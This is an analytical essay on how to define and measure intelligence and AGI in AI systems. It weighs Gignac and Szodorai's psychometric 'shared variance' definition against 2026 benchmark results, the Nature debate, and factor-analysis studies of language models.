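In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro criticises sceptics who can't say whether any success by a broadly trained system would count as intelligence. Gilestro doesn't mention Gignac and Szodorai, but deals at length with the objection that a model has already seen the answers. Gilestro considers it legitimate and necessary to check for overlap between training data and a particular test, but objects to dismissing every result because the model had training data, since people also learn mathematics by working through related problems.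 Gilestro asks sceptics to commit, before the results arrive, to a test that would change their minds. It should be one they can carry out and apply equally to people and animals.

Gignac and Szodorai deserve credit for including a test of intelligence in their operational definition. The test is a new, standardized task with objective scoring. They apply it to people as well as machines, and they published it before the results of 2026. They should therefore be willing to revise their verdict on AI if a system passes.

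### The results of 2026

In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 of the final answers right. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. The problems were unpublished, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the answers. The scoring was also objective, although several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right because the human solutions contained errors.

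Gignac and Szodorai might still class this physics test as a measure of achievement, as they do the American medical licensing exam, because anyone who takes it has studied the subject. The model had certainly learned a great deal of physics, so "artificial expertise" is a fair description of the result. But each calculation was also a new problem, so the result is evidence of intelligence by the looser standard they apply to vocabulary tests.

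An open problem in mathematics has no known answer that could have leaked. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and checking a proof this way is about as objective as scoring can be.

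Refuting the conjecture clearly satisfies the paper's abstract definition, because no person or machine had achieved that goal before. It fits the operational definition less well, because an open problem is not a standardized task. It has no fixed procedure or time limit, and the system can't be compared with others that attempted the same problem under the same conditions.

ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles, is both standardized and designed for novelty. (It is unrelated to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions that Gignac and Szodorai call ARC.) The first two versions consist of the coloured-grid puzzles. The organisation that runs the benchmark reports top scores only on puzzles outside the public set, to reduce the risk that a system has already seen them, according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At least two untrained members of the public solved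 each puzzle in the second version.

By November 2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on both versions of the ARC benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second. The individual puzzles were new to the models, but developers had known the format since 2019. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* says specialised models have turned abstraction into an optimisation problem, which is close to Gignac and Szodorai's concern that AI systems show achievement rather than intelligence.

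The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, offers a way to check this with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and then plan a solution. The games require no language and only very basic knowledge of the world. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

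Some models still do very well on the grid puzzles and very badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two grid versions but only 2.55% on the game version. This looks like the student whose memory for digits didn't extend to letters. But a model could be truly good at inferring rules from grids and still fail at the games, because they demand exploration and long sequences of actions.

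The strongest models no longer show this gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model that did so well on the physics calculations scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it had to decide what to write down and carry forward from turn to turn. It scored 99.9% when its hidden reasoning was also preserved between turns. The definition concerns maximal capacity, so the higher score is the relevant one. In that set-up, at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in using few actions, because this means learning the game from little experience.

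Other developers soon caught up. By 17 November, ARC Prize's results page listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. These figures are probably not from the standard set-up, since the page also lists GPT-6 at 99.95%.

ARC-AGI-3 fits most of the operational definition in that it has a fixed procedure and objective scoring, and every system must discover the rules and goal of each game for itself. The type of task may not have been new to Astra, though, because some of the games are public. Developers had months to practise on them or build similar ones, and ARC Prize doesn't report whether OpenAI did. Even if it did, the rules of the games in the test were still new to Astra. A person who had played many other puzzle games would be in much the same position, and few psychologists would say their success showed no intelligence.

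Gignac and Szodorai's conclusion that AI showed achievement rather than intelligence was reasonable for many of the systems they discussed, but it no longer holds for the strongest models. Only the strictest reading of "novel", which requires that the test-taker not know what type of task to expect, would still exclude those models' results. That reading would also exclude much of human intelligence testing.

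### The dispute in *Nature*

The wider debate about machine intelligence raises similar questions. In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that large language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Critics replied in the same journal. Neither the replies nor the two accounts of the commentary by the University of California and the philosophy site Daily Nous mention Gignac and Szodorai, so the debate bears on their argument only indirectly.

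The commentary's case rests on accumulated performance. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that its authors set out three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, achievements such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the best models have reached the first two, and that nobody demands the third of an individual person. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that we judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.

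They also think it matters little how a system acquired its abilities. In a passage that a Daily Nous reader quotes, they write that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who needed one. That is true of chess, but Gignac and Szodorai treat exceptional skill after long practice as expertise, so for them the example would show only that two people can be equally expert. Only success on new problems would show intelligence in Gignac and Szodorai's sense, so the autumn's results matter more to the commentary's case than the olympiad medals.

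The philosopher Tim Maudlin used a look-up table like Ned Block's to raise an objection on Daily Nous, and concluded that we must consider how an answer came about as well as whether it is right. Gignac and Szodorai's novelty requirement already excludes the table, because someone prepared every entry in advance. The requirement doesn't exclude a system that refutes an open conjecture, because no one knew the answer beforehand and so no one could have entered it.

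The reply closest to Gignac and Szodorai's position comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their letter to *Nature*. They complain that developers train systems on benchmarks, or on artificial data that closely resemble them, and that these systems do worse in real settings that differ only slightly. They add that even success on new items may not show flexible reasoning, as with pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people and could then do the same with photographs they had never seen.

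That warning about new items of a familiar type is fair, but it applies better to the grid puzzles than to games whose goal the player must discover. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors were also unimpressed by AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, noting that some had stayed open because they were obscure, but the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was not obscure. Their point about reliability is still serious for anyone who has to depend on these systems. However, Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence by the best a system can do, so an unreliable system can still meet their definition.

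In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) makes a more radical objection. Vannacci argues that the known mechanism of language models, predicting tokens (words or parts of words), is enough to explain their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. On this view, establishing general intelligence in a machine would require finding behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain. It is hard to see how any computer could pass that test, since whatever it does follows from its program, data and inputs. Gignac and Szodorai don't require such behaviour. In their definition, a machine achieves novel goals by means of computational algorithms, so finding an algorithm behind a success is no reason to deny that the success was intelligent.

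## Artificial general intelligence as shared variance

Gignac and Szodorai use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a pattern in the test scores of many machines, whereas most people use the term to mean a machine that is about as capable as a person. They take this idea from research on human intelligence, where "general" has had a statistical meaning since Spearman's 1904 work.

### What a general factor measures

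People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that look quite different. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is probably better than average at imagining how a shape would look from another angle. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. The average correlation between two tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

Factor analysis is a way of summarising such correlations. In its simplest form, the researcher supposes that every test score reflects one common factor plus something specific to that test. The strength of a test's relation to the factor is its loading, written $\lambda$ (lambda). If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

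$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Suppose three tests all correlate with each other at 0.64. Each test's loading on the shared factor must then be 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The square of a loading gives the share of a test's variance (the spread in its scores) that the factor explains, which here is 64%. The other 36% is specific to each test or comes from measurement error. In human IQ tests, the general factor, g, typically explains 35 to 50% of the variance.

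If every test-taker's score rose by 20 points on all three tests, everyone would still be as far above or below the average as before, so the correlations, the loadings and the 64% would stay the same. A general factor shows how scores vary together, but not how high they are.

Psychologists disagree about what g is, or whether it is anything more than a summary. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested the speed and efficiency of the brain. But Jensen also denied that g is a psychological process, because researchers can find it only by comparing people. Other psychologists prefer a network model, in which narrow abilities influence one another with no general factor behind them. For instance, a large vocabulary helps a child read, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Such mutual support would produce positive correlations between abilities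 without a common cause. Gignac and Szodorai accept that a network model might describe AI better too.

### The definition and its consequences

Gignac and Szodorai define AGI as a "theoretical construct representing the shared variance in AI systems' performance". If it exists, AI systems' scores on diverse tasks, including both verbal and spatial ones, would correlate positively. To look for it, researchers would give many tests to many AI systems and see whether a factor analysis produces a single factor on which every test loads positively.

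Gignac and Szodorai reject the two usual kinds of AGI definition. The first equates AGI with human-level performance. They object that g appears at every level of human ability, and that researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. The second defines AGI as a broad capability to perceive, understand, learn and act in many environments. They object that this describes intelligence in general, so it doesn't distinguish AGI from AI.

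The first objection shows only that the two fields use the same term differently, not that human-level performance is a confused or unimportant idea. The second objection is weaker because the paper's own definition of AI doesn't require breadth, so a separate word for systems that have it would be useful.

If AGI is shared variance, weak systems can show it too. A group of poor models whose scores on different tests rise and fall together has a general factor, just as a group of excellent models might. Gignac and Szodorai welcome this consequence and expect to find AGI across almost the whole range of AI performance.

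It is also unclear what it would mean for a single system to have AGI. Researchers can calculate a system's score on the general factor, but the score only shows how the system compares with the others they tested. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute rescales these scores so that the weakest of 19 models gets 0 and the strongest 100. Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat got the 0, even though it has some ability. A machine that outperformed people at everything would have no score if there were no other machines to compare it with.

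### The search for a general factor in AI

When Gignac and Szodorai wrote their paper, they knew of two unpublished studies. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than in people. But three factors described the scores best: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next piece of a text. Together they explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

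Gignac and Szodorai interpreted the same results differently. They took the average correlation of 0.39 between the three factors as a sign of a general factor above them. This is possible, but the correlation between reasoning and language modelling was only 0.22, and with so few models the true value could have been zero. Models trained to follow instructions also tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. Burnell and colleagues urged caution because their sample was small and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

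The other study, by David Ilić in 2023, covered 1,232 language models and 22 tasks. One factor explained 85% of the variance, far more than g explains in people.

Ilić and Gignac published a more careful version, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, in August 2024. They analysed scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, starting with 3,862 models and keeping 591 after removing near-duplicates. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and a model's score on it correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the adjustable values in its neural network. Most of the gain from size came below about 10 billion parameters.

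The correlations are high partly because the AI tests were very reliable, in part because some had thousands of questions. Measurement error lowers correlations, and human tests contain more of it. If human tests have a reliability of 0.75 to 0.80, as Ilić and Gignac think likely in practice, removing the error would raise the average human correlation to about 0.6, still below the figure for the models.

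But Ilić and Gignac's predicted model of abilities failed. They had sorted the tests into four of the CHC model's broad abilities (fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) and placed a general factor above them. The analysis gave two of the four negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor didn't fit well either. They then tried a general factor plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed for extra links between three pairs of similar tests. This version fitted acceptably, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the result as a two-factor model. Because Ilić and Gignac had adjusted this version to the same data they used to test it, its fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

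The way Ilić and Gignac sorted the tests was probably part of the problem. They classed HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, as a test of fluid reasoning, along with two tests of mathematical reasoning. But HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the mathematical tests, and at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading. Burnell and colleagues (2023) also found that HellaSwag grouped with comprehension tasks. A test may therefore measure a different ability in language models from the one it seems to require in people.

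Ilić and Gignac also did not claim to have found AGI. None of their tests was spatial, although Gignac's own definition requires spatial as well as verbal tasks, and none covered memory span or processing speed. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether the models showed intelligence or only achievement. They therefore called their factor "artificial general ability", which avoids both questions.

Later studies have kept finding a strong general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a single factor across leaderboard benchmarks, with some remaining correlations between tests of similar content. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks, and attributes this to many benchmarks measuring much the same thing. A general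 factor in AI might therefore mean that the systems have a general ability, that the tests aren't diverse enough, or both.

In a 2026 study, Krakauer examined whether the factor changes over time. The study covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had scores on all five main benchmarks. The first principal component, a close relative of a general factor, explained 90% of the variance, partly because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore estimated how much scores rose with release date and compared each model's scores with those expected for its date. After this adjustment, the correlations were still all positive, and the component still explained 77% of the variance.

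That 77% isn't directly comparable with the 65.6% in Ilić and Gignac's study, because a principal component also includes some of the variance specific to each test, which raises the figure. In the example of three tests that correlate at 0.64, the first principal component would explain 76% of the variance and the common factor only 64%. Krakauer's correlations averaged 0.71 after the correction for release date, so a common factor would explain about 71% of the variance, which is closer to Ilić and Gignac's result.

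Krakauer also argues that, apart from the general factor, models trade one ability off against another, because most correlations turned negative once the first component was removed. Those negative correlations are mostly a result of the arithmetic. All five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five sets of scores that add up to zero will correlate at about −0.25 on average, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The negative average therefore isn't evidence of a trade-off, though which pairs of tests stay positive may still be informative.

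### What the factor can and can't tell us about AI

A general factor describes differences between systems and needn't correspond to anything inside any one of them. A pattern across individuals can be absent or even reversed within each individual. For example, fast typists often make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes.

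Gignac and Szodorai partly answer this with a 2020 study by Schmiedek and colleagues, in which 101 people took nine tests of working memory, processing speed and memory for events on 100 occasions over six months. After adjusting for general improvement with practice, the researchers found that a person's scores on different abilities still tended to rise and fall together. The correlations were weaker within a person than between people, and the tests were too narrow to measure g well, but the result suggests that g may reflect something within a person.

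This doesn't automatically carry over to machines. One could run a single model with different amounts of computing time and see whether all its scores rise together. Gignac and Szodorai similarly propose varying the speed and efficiency of AI systems and observing how the correlations between their abilities change. Psychologists can't do this with people, so AI might help them test theories of g.

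Another problem is that many AI models are closely related. Developers often adapt someone else's model, so a sample of several hundred may contain far fewer independent cases. Of the 29 models Burnell and colleagues studied, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Ilić and Gignac reply that they removed 85% of their original models and that larger samples gave very similar results. But they compared only names and sizes in the last step of the selection, so two adaptations of the same model could both have remained if their names differed enough. The general factor probably isn't just a product of duplicates, since it also appears in Krakauer's small sample of major releases, but the studies are less precise than their sample sizes suggest.

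Shared training data could also produce the correlations. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Training a model on more and better text will probably raise its scores on history, law and medicine together. This explanation of the factor is plausible and compatible with the definition, which doesn't specify where shared variance must come from. Gignac and Szodorai suggest that "artificial general achievement" may be a better name for what the early studies found. AGI is therefore fairly easy to detect under the definition, but only because detecting it doesn't establish whether the systems have anything like a general ability to solve new problems.

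The definition has the most trouble when every system scores close to 100% on every test, because hardly any differences are left to correlate and the factor fades. By this definition, AGI would then seem to disappear just as machines mastered everything in the tests. Harder tests would bring the differences back, so this is partly a familiar measurement problem. It may already have affected Krakauer's results. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from the year to March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising. However, average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for the models to differ, and seven models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

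### AI metrics

This research depends on good tests, whatever one thinks of the definition. Gignac and Szodorai call for a discipline of "AI metrics", which would do for AI what psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, does for people. They complain that AI benchmark makers show no apparent awareness of reliability and validity, even in recent tests. They want tests of AI memory span and processing speed, and suggest using the CHC model to classify existing benchmarks. Researchers would have to check such a classification against data, as the trouble with HellaSwag shows.

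Gignac and Szodorai also want evidence that scores predict outcomes outside the tests. Human g matters largely because it predicts success at school and work, income, and lifespan. For AI, they suggest looking at contributions to science, productivity and quality of life, though they admit that good criteria will be hard to find for such varied systems.

Gignac and Ilić tried out part of this programme in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025). They used the scores of the same 591 models to cut three benchmarks to about 60 questions each, roughly the length of a long IQ test. The full HellaSwag has 10,042 questions. The short versions had reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99, and their scores correlated at about 0.90 with full-version scores. This is good enough for many purposes, though the ranking of two models with similar scores could easily reverse. Short tests are cheaper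 to run, and developers can make several equivalent versions. They are also short enough for people to finish, so researchers can give humans and machines the same test.

A general factor lacks information about level, which comparison with people would supply. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that factors drawn from a population of AI models are an unstable reference point because the population changes so quickly. They propose separate scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, anchored to the world's human population. In the original version of these scales, each step up means that about a tenth as many people would succeed. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate worldwide success rates from existing test results, such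 as those from PISA. The scales would keep their meaning if every current AI system were replaced, but their accuracy depends on those estimates.

### AGI as a level

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same CHC model as Gignac and Szodorai but reaches the kind of definition they reject. It defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten broad abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. A system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI.

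GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on this scale, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have replaced both, so these scores don't describe the best systems of late 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Gignac and Szodorai only for their discussion of psychometrics and AI testing, and don't take up the proposal that AGI is shared variance. They also cite Ilić and Gignac for a link between capabilities and the computing used in training, although that study measured the number of parameters instead. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the CHC model, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so accepting the model doesn't commit anyone to Gignac and Szodorai's view of AGI.

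Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. A total can also hide a serious weakness, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new from one day to the next. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

Factor analysis can miss such a weakness. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every system in a sample scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so researchers have to leave the test out. The remaining tests could then show a very strong general factor even though all the systems lack the same basic ability.
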